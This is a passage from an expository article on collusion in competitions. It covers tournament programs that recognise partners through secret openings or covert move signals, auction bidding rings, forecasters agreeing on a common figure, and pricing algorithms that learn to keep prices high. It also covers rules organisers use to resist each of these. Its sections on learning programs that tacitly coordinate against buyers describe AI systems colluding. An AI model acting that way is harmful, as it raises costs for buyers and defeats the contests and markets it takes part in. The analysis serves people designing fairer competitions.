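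1. Take any program $M$, and ask whether it ever stops.
2. Build a first player that runs $M$ before doing anything else. If $M$ stops, the player cooperates $i$ times and then defects $j$ times.
3. Build a second player that simply cooperates $i+j$ times.
4. These two players collude, by the definition, exactly when $M$ stops. A perfect collusion checker would therefore reveal whether $M$ stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

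The proof relies on programs that may run forever. A real tournament has a time limit and a fixed number of rounds, so an organiser can answer this question by playing the match and looking at the moves. The theorem also does not limit how well a checker can do on the programs people actually submit.

To find the secret opening of a single helper, an organiser may have to try every possible string of moves. There are about a trillion strings of 40 moves, which can be too many to test. If the leader has also entered, the organiser doesn't need to search, because the leader plays the right string against the helper and the match record shows a very one-sided result.

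It is harder to tell whether anyone arranged that result. By the simplified definition, a program that always defects colludes with one that always cooperates, even if strangers wrote them. Slany and Kienreich found a realistic case in a 2005 league that allowed one program per team. The winner, APavlov, finished 1.2 per cent ahead of their program, OmegaTitForTat. They noticed that two of the lowest-scoring programs kept cooperating with APavlov while it defected, and suspected collusion. Then they found that both programs had done the same for OmegaTitForTat, although Slany and Kienreich had arranged nothing with anyone. APavlov and OmegaTitForTat both try to restore cooperation after accidental breakdowns, and the moves they use to do so seem to have triggered this behaviour by chance.

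They conclude that collusion is "essentially undetectable" in such cases. This is true of the agreement itself, but an organiser can see how many points each entry received from every other entry. That is enough to adjust the scoring, but not to accuse anyone of cheating.

### Signals in ordinary moves

Signalling in the prisoner's dilemma loses points, since every opening move affects the score. In many other games, a player can signal without losing points by choosing between equally good moves. Murdoch and Zieliński describe how they used this to win a student programming competition at Cambridge in *Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games*.

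The game was Connect-4 with an added option to pass. Players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four. Programs received only a column number from their opponents. Each program played every other in a league, with two points for winning a match and one for a draw, and the top five went on to a knockout. The rules banned direct communication but not collusion.

Murdoch and Zieliński found a method that guaranteed at least a draw in every game. It seldom won, but it often left several equally safe moves, and their programs used a shared secret formula to choose among them. After ten moves, a program treated its opponent as a partner if the opponent had followed the formula throughout. At least 960 sequences of moves were possible by then, so even an unrelated program using the same method for securing draws had at most about a 1 in 960 chance of matching by accident.

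When a helper recognised its partner as a designated winner, it passed on every turn until it lost. The winner didn't need to recognise other entries, so its source code contained no evidence of collusion.

Three people from their research group each entered ten programs, for 30 of the 43 entries. The group's programs took the top six places in the league, and so filled all five places in the knockout. The two best scored 142 points each, while the best independent program scored 99.

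An organiser could try to stop such signals by treating every inferior move as suspicious. Ritchey and Rego, in *Covert Channels in Combinatorial Games*, estimated that under this rule one player could still send about 7.5 bits per game and the other about 4.3. Even 4.3 bits can distinguish about 20 messages, and a helper needs only to know whether its opponent is the leader.

### Recognition that nobody designed

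Training can also produce recognition signals that no programmer wrote. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) describes small programs trained to take over a population playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each population began with equal numbers of copies of the program being trained and of one of 150 opponents. At every step, the simulation copied a program, favouring those with higher scores, and removed another at random, until only one kind was left. An evolutionary algorithm kept the programs that took over most often and made altered versions of them.

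Two of the three resulting programs developed a secret opening. One cooperates twice, then defects, and afterwards cooperates if its opponent made the same moves. When the other meets a copy of itself, both cooperate once, defect twice and cooperate from then on. It defects against nearly every other opponent. The third program, trained with errors in 1 per cent of moves, developed no such opening.

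The training rewarded a program for the success of its copies, which is also what an owner of many entries wants. An owner could therefore produce a team by training copies together for their joint success, without writing a recognition rule that an organiser could find. Programs trained separately can also learn to coordinate without needing to recognise one another.

### What each rule removes

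**Entry caps** limit the number of helpers. In 2005 the organisers allowed 20 programs per institution, and Southampton still won the league that included errors by 5 per cent. Au and Nau (2006) report in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* that their own honest program would have won under a cap of 10. But the formula above shows that a cap of two or more is not safe against a leader that already plays as well as anyone. A cap also depends on identity checks to stop an owner from entering under several names. In the 2005 league without errors, another program entered under the fictional name Ionescu came fifth.

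Scoring that ignores the points helper entries give their partners removes the benefit of collusion. In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance in the 2005 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Competition*, Au (2006) recalculated the 2005 results without matches against some of the helpers from three teams. With three helpers per team left out, his best program passed the runner-up, and with nine left out it passed the winner. Its average score rose by about 3.9 points for each helper left out per team, while the winner's rose by 0.33. Au had an interest in this result because it favoured his own program, but he used the organisers' match data.

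The method works only if the organiser knows which entries are helpers. An organiser who doesn't know could drop each entry's few best and worst matches. This would remove gifts and sabotage from a small team, but also some results that reflect real skill. Averaging the scores of everything an owner enters is simpler, and Au and Nau found that it put the 2005 teams well behind their own program. But in the simulations by Rogers and colleagues, teams of three or more had a higher average than any rival when moves could go wrong. Averaging also penalises an honest submitter who enters one strong program and one experiment.

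Random pairing stops owners from choosing whom their entries meet, but it doesn't stop the entries from recognising each other. If 20 of 223 entries are helpers, they make up 9 per cent of a leader's opponents on average, whether it plays everyone or a random 50. Restricting matches to neighbours on a grid doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Duncan and colleagues (2021) found in *Collective Strategies With a Master-Slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial-Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that teams with secret openings also beat tit-for-tat on a grid. Pairing entries with similar ratings should work better when helpers lose often, because they soon drop too far down the ranking to meet their leader.

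Adding noise can help colluding teams. In the simulations, reversing one move in ten raised a three-member team's chance of winning from 36 to 86 per cent. Errors disrupt recognition, but they do more damage to honest programs, which retaliate against accidental defections, while partners that have recognised each other ignore them. Noise might be a better defence in a game where honest play doesn't depend on trust, though it would also make the ranking less accurate.

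Elimination formats are meant to remove helpers before they can give their leader many points. This works moderately well in the prisoner's dilemma without errors, where helpers score badly. When there are errors, helpers gain so much by cooperating with one another that they finish just behind their leader, and removing the lowest scorers removes honest programs instead. The "remove worst" format reduced larger teams' success, but mainly because it made the result more random. When Rogers and colleagues repeated each league to average out the luck, teams did better than before.

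Murdoch and Zieliński tried a similar rule on their Connect-4 results, repeatedly removing the lowest scorers and every point that others had won from them. This eliminated all the pure helpers and the advantage they gave the designated winners, but it didn't produce a single winner because the designated winners then tied with the good independent programs.

A knockout limits gifts more strictly, since the winner of a 64-entry knockout plays only six matches. Losing on purpose can still help a partner. Suppose Alice and Bob are colluding. Both can beat Carol, Carol can beat Dave, and Dave can beat both Alice and Bob. If Alice is drawn against Carol, she can lose on purpose so that Carol goes on to eliminate Dave, and Bob then beats Carol in the final.

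In this draw, the winner of Alice's match against Carol plays Dave, and the winner of that match plays Bob. If Alice had beaten Carol, Dave would have beaten Alice and then Bob.

*Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2016) shows that in a knockout drawn at random, two entries can raise their combined chance of winning by at most one third by fixing the match between them. No rule that always picks an undefeated entry when there is one can guarantee a lower limit. To see why, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat everyone else. Any two of them can fix their match so that one is undefeated and certain to win. Without collusion, the three entries' chances of winning add up to at most 1, so some pair has a combined chance of at most two thirds and gains at least one third by colluding.

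A league decided by the number of wins can be far more vulnerable to collusion. If 21 entries would all finish with the same number of wins, any two can fix their match so that one of them comes first. Without collusion, at least one pair would have had a combined chance of at most 2/21 (about 10 per cent) of coming first.

The limit for random knockouts is much lower when entries are closely matched. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (Ding, 2021) shows that if no entry has more than a $1/2+\varepsilon$ chance of winning any match, two colluders can raise their joint chance of winning the tournament by at most $\varepsilon/3+2\varepsilon^2/3$. For example, the limit is 4 percentage points if the favourite never has more than a 60 per cent chance of winning a match.

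Larger groups of colluders can gain more. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) constructs a rule that limits three colluders to a gain of one half, improving on the previous best limit of 31/60. Murdoch and Zieliński's group had thirty entries.

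## Auctions and forecasting contests in which submitters collude

Collusion is simpler in an auction than in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, where a helper has to recognise its leader and then lose to it. An auction helper only has to stay out of the bidding. Separately owned bidders can arrange this in a short conversation, and identity checks don't stop them because they all use their real names.

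Suppose bidders A, B and C value an item at 10, 8 and 3. In a second-price auction, if all three bid honestly, A wins the item for 8 and gains 2. If A and B form a ring and B doesn't bid, A pays 3 and gains 7. The organiser loses 5, which A and B can share. A and C would gain nothing by forming a ring, because B's bid would still set the price at 8.

### How a ring chooses a winner and divides the gain

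Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, interviewed auctioneers and members of rings, which are groups of colluding bidders. They found that rings invite anyone likely to bid seriously, and that two rings at the same auction merge. One member bids for the ring, while others may make a few harmless bids to hide the collusion. The members then hold a private auction, the *knockout*, to decide who keeps the item, and share the difference between the knockout price and the price paid at the main auction. One retired auctioneer said that in 40 years he had never attended an auction without a ring.

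A bidding ring has to find out which member values the item most, and members may lie about this. Graham and Marshall describe a scheme in which members do best by reporting their values truthfully.

1. Before the auction, an outsider who acts as the ring's banker pays every member the same fixed sum.
2. Each member privately tells the banker what the item is worth to them.
3. The member with the highest report bids that amount in the real auction. The others bid zero or stay away.
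4. If this member wins, they pay the organiser the auction price. They also pay the banker the difference between the ring's second-highest report and that price, if the report is higher.

In the example, A pays 3 to the organiser and 5 to the banker. A would have paid the same total of 8 without a ring, so A has no reason to misreport. The members profit from the fixed sum the banker pays each of them, which is an equal share of the ring's average gain. If that average is 5, A and B receive 2.50 each and the banker breaks even over many auctions.

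Equal shares attract people who join only to be paid, so real rings often hold several knockouts, each with fewer members than the last. Suppose four members value an item at 10, 7, 6 and 2 more than the ring paid for it. All four split the first 2 equally, the top three split the next 4, the top two split the next 1, and the strongest member keeps the last 3. Their total gains are 5.33, 2.33, 1.83 and 0.50.

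McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, distinguish strong rings, which can pay their members and keep newcomers out, from weak rings, which can't make payments. A strong ring in effect auctions the item again among its members. A weak ring can do no better than have everyone submit the same bid. The organiser then breaks the tie, so the winner may be the member who values the item least. Preventing payments between submitters therefore makes a ring less efficient but doesn't stop it from lowering the price.

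### Why the type of auction matters

In the second-price auction, A and B don't need to trust each other. A still bids 10, so B can win only by paying 10 for an item worth 8. B could spoil the deal by bidding 8, but would gain nothing.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so to get the item for little more than 3, A has to bid that amount, say 3.10. B can then bid 3.20 and gain 4.80, nearly twice the 2.50 that the ring would have paid. A can prevent this only by bidding about 8, which leaves nothing to share. Marshall and Marx (2006) show in *Bidder collusion* that a ring unable to control its members' bids can remove all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction. Graham and Marshall knew of rings in first-price auctions, but these always included every bidder and seemed unstable.

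The second-price auction is the only rule that meets all of Pan and colleagues' conditions for resisting false names, but it also lets a ring of bidders keep colluding without enforcement. An organiser therefore has to choose whether to make false names or collusion harder.

First-price auctions don't eliminate bidding rings, and the harm can spread beyond the contracts a ring wins. Cornerstone Research's *Bid Rigging and Umbrella Damages* (2023) cites an estimate for milk auctions in Texas that losses from higher prices charged by suppliers outside the cartel were between 35 and 100 per cent of the losses the cartel caused directly.

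### What real rings earned

The best records of bidder collusion come from 11 stamp dealers who rigged auctions, mainly in New York, for 15 to 20 years until 1997. Asker (2010) analysed the ring's bids and payments from its last year in *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*. Before each sale, the dealers held their own auction, called a knockout, by sending bids to a taxi driver, whom they paid $30 an hour plus $50 from each active member. The driver or another agent then usually bid at the sale for the knockout winner, up to the amount of the winning knockout bid.

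For one lot at Sotheby's in June 1997, four ring members bid $9,000, $8,000, $7,500 and $5,100 in the knockout, and the ring bought the lot for $6,750. The winner kept half of each step from the purchase price up to the second-highest bid, and the losers whose bids reached the top of that step split the other half equally. The winner therefore paid $437.50 to the second bidder, $187.50 to the third, and nothing to the fourth, who had bid less than the purchase price.

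Because a higher losing bid earned a larger payment, members bid more than the stamps were worth to them. Asker estimates that a dealer who valued a lot at $800 would bid about $877. As a result, the ring's agent also overbid in the real auction.

Asker estimated the damage using lots that exactly two members wanted. In the auctions it won, the ring lowered the price 27 per cent of the time, by an average of 17 per cent, and may have raised it up to 19 per cent of the time. Sellers lost an average of $27 to $37 per lot that the ring won. Simply comparing the price with the second-highest knockout bid would have put the loss at $74. Rival bidders lost at least as much as sellers, because the ring sometimes outbid them for stamps they valued more than its members did, or made them pay more. Asker concludes that the dealers profited from the ring overall.

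Other rings took much more from sellers. Asker cites a study of a property ring that may have lowered prices by up to 32 per cent, and describes the sale of an English country-house library in 1919, when rings were still legal in Britain. A ring of 81 booksellers paid £3,161 at the auction, then raised another £10,292 in knockouts among themselves. The seller received less than a quarter of the total. The stamp ring may have taken less partly because more serious bidders remained outside it.

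An illegal bidding ring can't sue a member who refuses to pay. In 1985, three American companies agreed that one of them would win a government timber auction and share the logs. That company won, but the others never received their shares, and the head of one of them became the government's main witness. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, use the case to show how much a ring depends on collecting from its winner.

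### Making an auction harder to rig

The simplest defence is a *reserve price*, below which the organiser won't sell. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the organiser has no use for the item. If all $N$ bidders join a ring, it buys at the reserve price $r$ whenever at least one member values the item above $r$. The organiser's average revenue is

$$r\left(1-\left(\frac{r}{100}\right)^N\right),$$

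which is highest at $r=100/(N+1)^{1/N}$. The best reserve is 58 against a ring of two and 70 against a ring of five. Without a ring it would be 50, however many people bid.

With a reserve of 70 against a ring of five, the organiser sells the item five times out of six and earns about 58 on average. Five honest bidders would pay about 67 on average even with no reserve, so the reserve limits the loss but doesn't remove it. Graham and Marshall add that, with values spread this way, fewer than five bidders do worse by all colluding than by bidding honestly once the organiser raises the reserve in response. They may still collude, because each gains by joining the ring at any given reserve.

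Hiding who has registered can hinder a ring more, because it lets members cheat each other. Many rings collect money only from a member who wins. Suppose A registers a second name, Z, without telling B. A reports the highest value to the ring, bids nothing as A and bids 10 as Z. B stays away, and Z wins and pays 3, the second-highest bid. The ring can't tell that Z is A, so A pays it nothing. If B expects this, B has no reason to stay away. Marshall and Marx prove that a ring that collects only from winners can't achieve its full gain in a second-price auction with hidden registration.

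The same secrecy is less useful in an ascending auction that shows who is leading. B can promise to stop bidding only when A is visibly in the lead, and keep bidding against any unfamiliar name, so A gains nothing by entering as Z. The organiser therefore has to hide the identities of active bidders as well as the registration list.

Strictly enforcing a limit of one name per owner takes away the second name that a ring member could use to cheat the ring, which conflicts with the usual case for the limit. In a second-price auction for one item, extra names gain their owner nothing. An organiser could therefore verify every bidder but let each use several pseudonyms, and keep the list of who owns which pseudonym private. This would be a mistake on a leaderboard, where extra names give an owner more chances to win.

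Hidden registration doesn't stop a ring that can collect payments before the auction, regardless of who later wins. It also helps the organiser's own staff to favour a bidder. Marshall and Marx suggest automating the auction and publishing the results afterwards, so that outsiders can check them but the ring can't use them during the bidding.

Bidders can use their bids to send messages. In American auctions of radio spectrum, they signalled to one another with the last three digits of their bids, some of which ran to hundreds of millions of dollars. An organiser can prevent this by accepting only round numbers. Rules meant to ensure competition can also lead to fake competitors. Russian auctions of oil and gas leases required at least two registered bidders. Many auctions with exactly two bidders ended after a single bid, and many of the bidders in them never won a lease. Marshall and Marx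 suspect that one bidder often registered twice or had an agent register.

Repeated meetings strengthen a ring because a member who cheats can lose future earnings. In the first-price example, B earns 2.50 per auction by cooperating, or nearly 5 once by cheating. If cheating ends the ring and the same values recur, B earns nothing afterwards. B then expects to earn more by cheating only if the chance of another auction is below about one half. An organiser can reduce that chance by holding one large auction instead of many small ones, or by changing which bidders meet each other.

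Bidders who can talk to each other can collude even if they meet only once. *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* reports laboratory experiments in which two bidders could communicate before a one-off auction. Although their agreements weren't binding, communication greatly changed bids and results in both first-price and second-price auctions.

### Forecasters who agree on one figure

Collusion among forecasters can work without anyone staying away. Organisers often pay forecasters by a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which each expects to earn most by reporting their true estimate. One example is the quadratic score already used for weighted-score wagering. In symbols, a forecast $p$ scores

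$$s(p)=1-(p-x)^2 ,$$

where $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is $b$ expects a score of

$$1-b(1-b)-(p-b)^2 .$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when $p=b$.

Suppose the organiser pays $100 times the score, and two forecasters put the probability of an event at 20 and 80 per cent. If both report honestly, one earns $36 and the other $96, for a total of $132 either way. If both report 50 per cent, each earns $75, for a total of $150. They can agree in advance to divide the money so that each receives $9 more than honest reporting would have paid, whether or not the event happens.

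This works because of an identity about squared errors. If $\bar p$ is the average of $m$ forecasts, then

$$\sum_i (p_i-x)^2=\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2+m(\bar p-x)^2 .$$

The first sum on the right measures how much the forecasters disagree. If they all report their average, that sum falls to zero and the organiser pays them that much more. Two forecasters who believe 40 and 60 per cent gain a ninth as much as two who believe 20 and 80, because their beliefs are a third as far apart and the gain grows with the square of the gap.

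The organiser loses information as well as money. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, point out that collusion hides whether the experts disagreed and which of them was accurate. It can also hide their average. If three experts put the probability of an event at 40, 50 and 90 per cent, they profit by all reporting the same figure anywhere between 54.6 and 63.7 per cent, so the organiser can't infer that their average is 60.

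Neyman and Roughgarden trace the observation to the decision theorist Simon French in 1983. Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, showed that under every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event, not just the quadratic rule, forecasters who disagree can earn more if they all submit a suitable common forecast. The best common forecast isn't always the average. A website that collects forecasts could exploit this without the forecasters' knowledge by submitting the common forecast for everyone, paying each person what their own forecast would have earned, and keeping the surplus.

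Chun and Shachter prove that scoring forecasters relative to one another has the same weakness, as long as at least one forecaster is outside the colluding group. Their result covers weighted-score wagering, the staking rule under which entering under extra names gains nothing. In the earlier example, two people staked $50 each, one on 20 per cent and the other on 80 per cent, and a third made a guaranteed $3 by staking $50 on 50 per cent. If the first two both report 50 per cent, nobody wins or loses, so together they avoid losing the $3. Lambert and colleagues' result that a group does best by reporting honestly applies only when its members share one estimate.

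### Removing the riskless profit

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any rule could reward honesty and also prevent this kind of collusion. Neyman and Roughgarden found one. With $m$ forecasters and the quadratic score, a version of their rule pays forecaster $i$

$$s(p_i)-(m-1)^2 s(\bar p_{-i})+\alpha a_i ,$$

plus a fixed fee if the organiser wants to avoid negative payments. Here $\bar p_{-i}$ is the average of the other forecasts, $a_i$ is the probability that this average gave to what actually happened, and $\alpha$ is any negative number. Only the first term depends on forecaster $i$'s own report, so each forecaster acting alone still does best by being honest.

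The first two terms make a group's total payment depend only on its members' average report. The third term ensures that changing this average lowers the total for at least one outcome. Suppose two colluders put the chance of an event at 20 and 80 per cent, and another forecaster reports 50. If the event happens, the first two terms give the colluders −3.15 and −1.35 for honest reports, or −2.25 each if both report 50. The total is −4.50 either way, so they gain nothing by both reporting their average.

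The rule is hard to use with many forecasters. With 30 forecasters, the accuracy of the others' average counts 841 times as much as a forecaster's own accuracy. If payments can vary by at most $1,000, a forecaster's accuracy can change their own payment by only just over a dollar.

The rule also allows what Neyman and Roughgarden call *expected arbitrage*, collusion that raises expected earnings but carries some risk. If more than two forecasters all believe 50 per cent, they expect to earn more in total when everyone reports 100. An owner with two entries can exploit the same weakness. Suppose the owner believes 70 per cent and a third forecaster reports 50. Leaving out the third term, two honest reports have an expected total of −4.66, while two reports of 0 have an expected total of −4.10. Any negative $\alpha$ widens the gap. Because each entry earns more when the other is wrong, a rule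 designed to stop collusion can reward an owner of two entries for submitting the opposite of what they believe.

Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether any strictly proper rule avoids expected arbitrage. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) proposes dividing forecasters into random pairs and paying each the difference between their own score and their partner's. Two colluders who are paired together can't gain, since their payments always add up to zero. But the proof considers only this case, and two colluders among 30 forecasters have just a 1 in 29 chance of being paired together. Otherwise, both face outsiders, and colluders who believe 20 and 80 per cent still gain by both reporting 50. Random pairing therefore doesn't resolve the question, although Edwards presents it as resolved.

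### Contests with a single prize

Most contests pay only the top entries, which rewards exaggeration even without collusion. For example, a forecaster who believes an event is 70 per cent likely might report 95 per cent to get ahead of the others. Some competitors plan for this systematically. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest, said that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five (quoted in Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, 2021).

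Colluders who share a single prize have a reason to submit different forecasts rather than the same one. With three yes-or-no questions, eight submitters can cover every combination of answers, so one of them is sure to get a perfect score.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest can produce only a limited number of results, while a forecaster can choose any probability, so some false reports must do as well as the truth. Their solution is a lottery, called ELF, in which accuracy improves a forecaster's chance of winning. With $n$ forecasters and one event, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

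$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\left(s(p_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(p_j)\right).$$

A better expected score always gives a forecaster a better chance of winning, so honesty is the best strategy. But the prize depends heavily on luck. If two forecasters report 80 and 90 per cent and the event happens, their scores are 0.96 and 0.99, and the more accurate forecaster has a 51.5 per cent chance of winning. With 30 entrants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 1 in 15 chance.

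For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose I-ELF, a variant that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But if one of two forecasters has an average score 0.03 higher than the other's, it takes about 3,000 questions for the better one to have a 95 per cent chance of winning. AI models can easily answer that many, but the guarantees also require the questions to be independent, and many questions about the same election or economy are not.

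Neither lottery was designed to stop collusion or false names. Each entry in ELF starts with an equal chance, so an owner who submits five copies against nine equally accurate rivals wins 36 per cent of the time, as on a vote leaderboard. Colluders also still gain by averaging their forecasts. In a field of ten, two colluders who put the probability of an event at 20 and 80 per cent raise their joint chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points if both report 50 per cent, whether or not the event occurs.

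## Coordination that no submitter arranged

Tacit coordination requires neither an agreement, as a ring does, nor an owner who builds an entry to lose, as a helper does. An organiser who could rule out rings and helpers would still face it. Economists have studied it mostly in pricing.

### Pricing programs that learn to charge more

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market.

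1. Each program sells one product, which costs 1 to make. In every period, both choose a price at the same moment from 15 options. If each firm cared only about the current period, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93.
2. Each program remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation and each price it could choose, it stores an estimate of its future profit. This makes a table of 3,375 numbers.
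3. After each period, the program updates the number for the price it has just charged. It replaces the old estimate $Q$ with

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q+\alpha\left(\pi+\delta\,Q^{*}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the profit it has just made and $Q^{*}$ is its highest estimate for the situation it now faces. In the main experiment, $\alpha$, the weight on new experience, is 0.15, and $\delta$, the weight on the future, is 0.95. This method is called *Q-learning*.

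4. The programs begin by choosing prices at random. Random choices gradually become rarer, and the programs increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate.
5. A session ends when neither program's preferred choices have changed for 100,000 periods. The main experiment has 1,000 sessions.

Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they exchanged no messages. Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by

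$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a firm's average profit at the end, $\pi^{N}$ its profit at the competitive prices and $\pi^{M}$ its profit under monopoly. The average was 85 per cent, so the two programs captured most of what a monopolist could have gained. With three firms it was 64 per cent, and with four 56 per cent.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, for example from its usual 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices were usually back to normal after five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs with no memory, which can't respond to a rival's last price, stayed close to competitive prices. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish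 undercutting.

### Punishment or habit

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. They then switched off learning and ran further tests, and the results make punishment a much less convincing explanation.

First, they forced one program to *raise* its price. The rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it had after an undercut. Calvano and colleagues had noticed that after a small forced cut, both programs cut further before recovering, and doubted that a system simply drifting back to its resting point would do this. But a forced price rise sets off the same slump, so the slump is not specifically a response to undercutting. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to their usual prices from all 225 situations,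 so any disturbance in those pairs would have ended the same way.

A rule that reacts to every departure could still deter undercutting, so the stronger test is whether undercutting pays. A one-period price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that the best long-term plan against each partner's fixed table would have raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Calvano and colleagues had estimated the profit their programs were missing at only about 0.2 per cent. The critics think this figure counts only a single departure from the usual prices, not longer plans. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4 per cent, so training length also explains some of the difference.

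Prices therefore seem to stay high mainly because the programs stop experimenting before they find profitable plans. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) supports this with a proof about Q-learning programs that stop experimenting. The proof gives conditions under which high prices then lock in, and a minimum probability that they emerge.

Buyers pay the same high price under either explanation, but an organiser can do more about it if the cause is habit. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, with learning still off, the average price fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test with learning left on, and their profit measure fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

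An organiser who freezes entries and matches them with unfamiliar opponents can therefore expect little coordination of this kind, as long as the owners trained their entries separately. If entries keep learning during the competition and meet the same opponents repeatedly, coordination has time to develop.

### Slow learning and simple markets

The most obvious objection to the pricing experiment is that the programs learn very slowly. At one typical setting, they needed an average of 850,000 periods, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes.

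Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms can train their programs in simulation first. But coordination is mostly specific to the pair of programs that learned it, so prior training gives only a head start. Calvano and colleagues also point out that Q-learning is slow by design because it updates one number at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned collusive pricing much faster in the same market, though only in some of the runs. Slow learning is also less of an obstacle in an AI tournament, where an organiser can quickly run a million rounds.

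Another objection is that the market and the programs are artificial. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices. The paper also cites work in which Q-learning programs did not collude when they experimented enough.

Calvano and colleagues tested many variations of their market. Random changes in demand lowered the profit measure to between 70 and 80 per cent, and a third firm that kept entering and leaving lowered it to just under 60. Offering 100 possible prices instead of 15 left it at 70 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that adding prices had a much larger effect when they held training at two million periods. With 100 possible prices, the average price was only 24 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues have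 called algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is hard to assess.

### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real market. It studies German petrol stations, which must report their prices publicly. Software that learns how to set petrol prices became widely available there in 2017, but stations didn't announce when they adopted it.

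The researchers inferred adoption from each station's behaviour, as two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). They looked for sudden changes in four things: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil, and how strongly it responded to local weather. If at least two of these changed within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

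Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, which could explain a difference in their profits. So the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters often help pay for new technology. This works as long as a brand's support for the software didn't coincide with another change that raised its stations' margins.

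Adoption raised margins, the gap between price and cost, by roughly 15 per cent on average. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none had. Assad's earlier working paper reported lower figures, 9 per cent overall and 28 per cent in two-station markets, which other accounts still cite.

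The pattern fits weaker competition much better than it fits improved demand prediction, which should also have benefited stations with no competitor. Clark and Ershov add that once all the stations in a market had adopted the software, they became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own. A station that expects this response has little reason to cut first.

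The researchers couldn't tell whether the stations' programs learned this separately, because they didn't know which software each station used. If competitors bought the same product, its supplier could have linked their prices without any contact between them. Clark and Ershov describe this as a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, in which one supplier collects data from competing firms and advises them all. They count more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, which makes pricing software for apartment buildings, filed in 2022 and 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the software allowed owners to coordinate on higher rents. A similar class action, filed in January 2023, concerns hotel operators in Las Vegas.

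An AI competition can easily have such a hub. Thirty honest submitters may all build on one company's model without ever contacting one another.

### Learning bidders in auctions

Learning programs can also coordinate on low bids. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated two Q-learning bidders competing for an item worth 1 to each. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. After a million auctions, the organiser earned an average of 0.95 per auction under second-price rules and 0.24 under first-price rules.

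These bidders kept no record of earlier auctions except their profit estimates, so they couldn't carry out a planned punishment. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one tries 0.35, it wins every time and earns 0.65. The other earns nothing, so it starts experimenting and may also arrive at 0.35. Both then earn 0.325, which is less than their profit estimates for 0.30, and their bids tend to drift back down. A bidder that wins by a wide margin also learns to lower its bid until it is just above its rival's.

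Neither downward pull exists in a second-price auction. A bidder who wins with 0.60 against 0.35 pays 0.35, so it has no reason to bid less. The loser has to bid above 0.60 to win, so bids climb to the top. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations, for example by starting the bidders at low bids. As long as the bidders experimented enough, second-price bids still rose to the competitive level and first-price bids stayed low.

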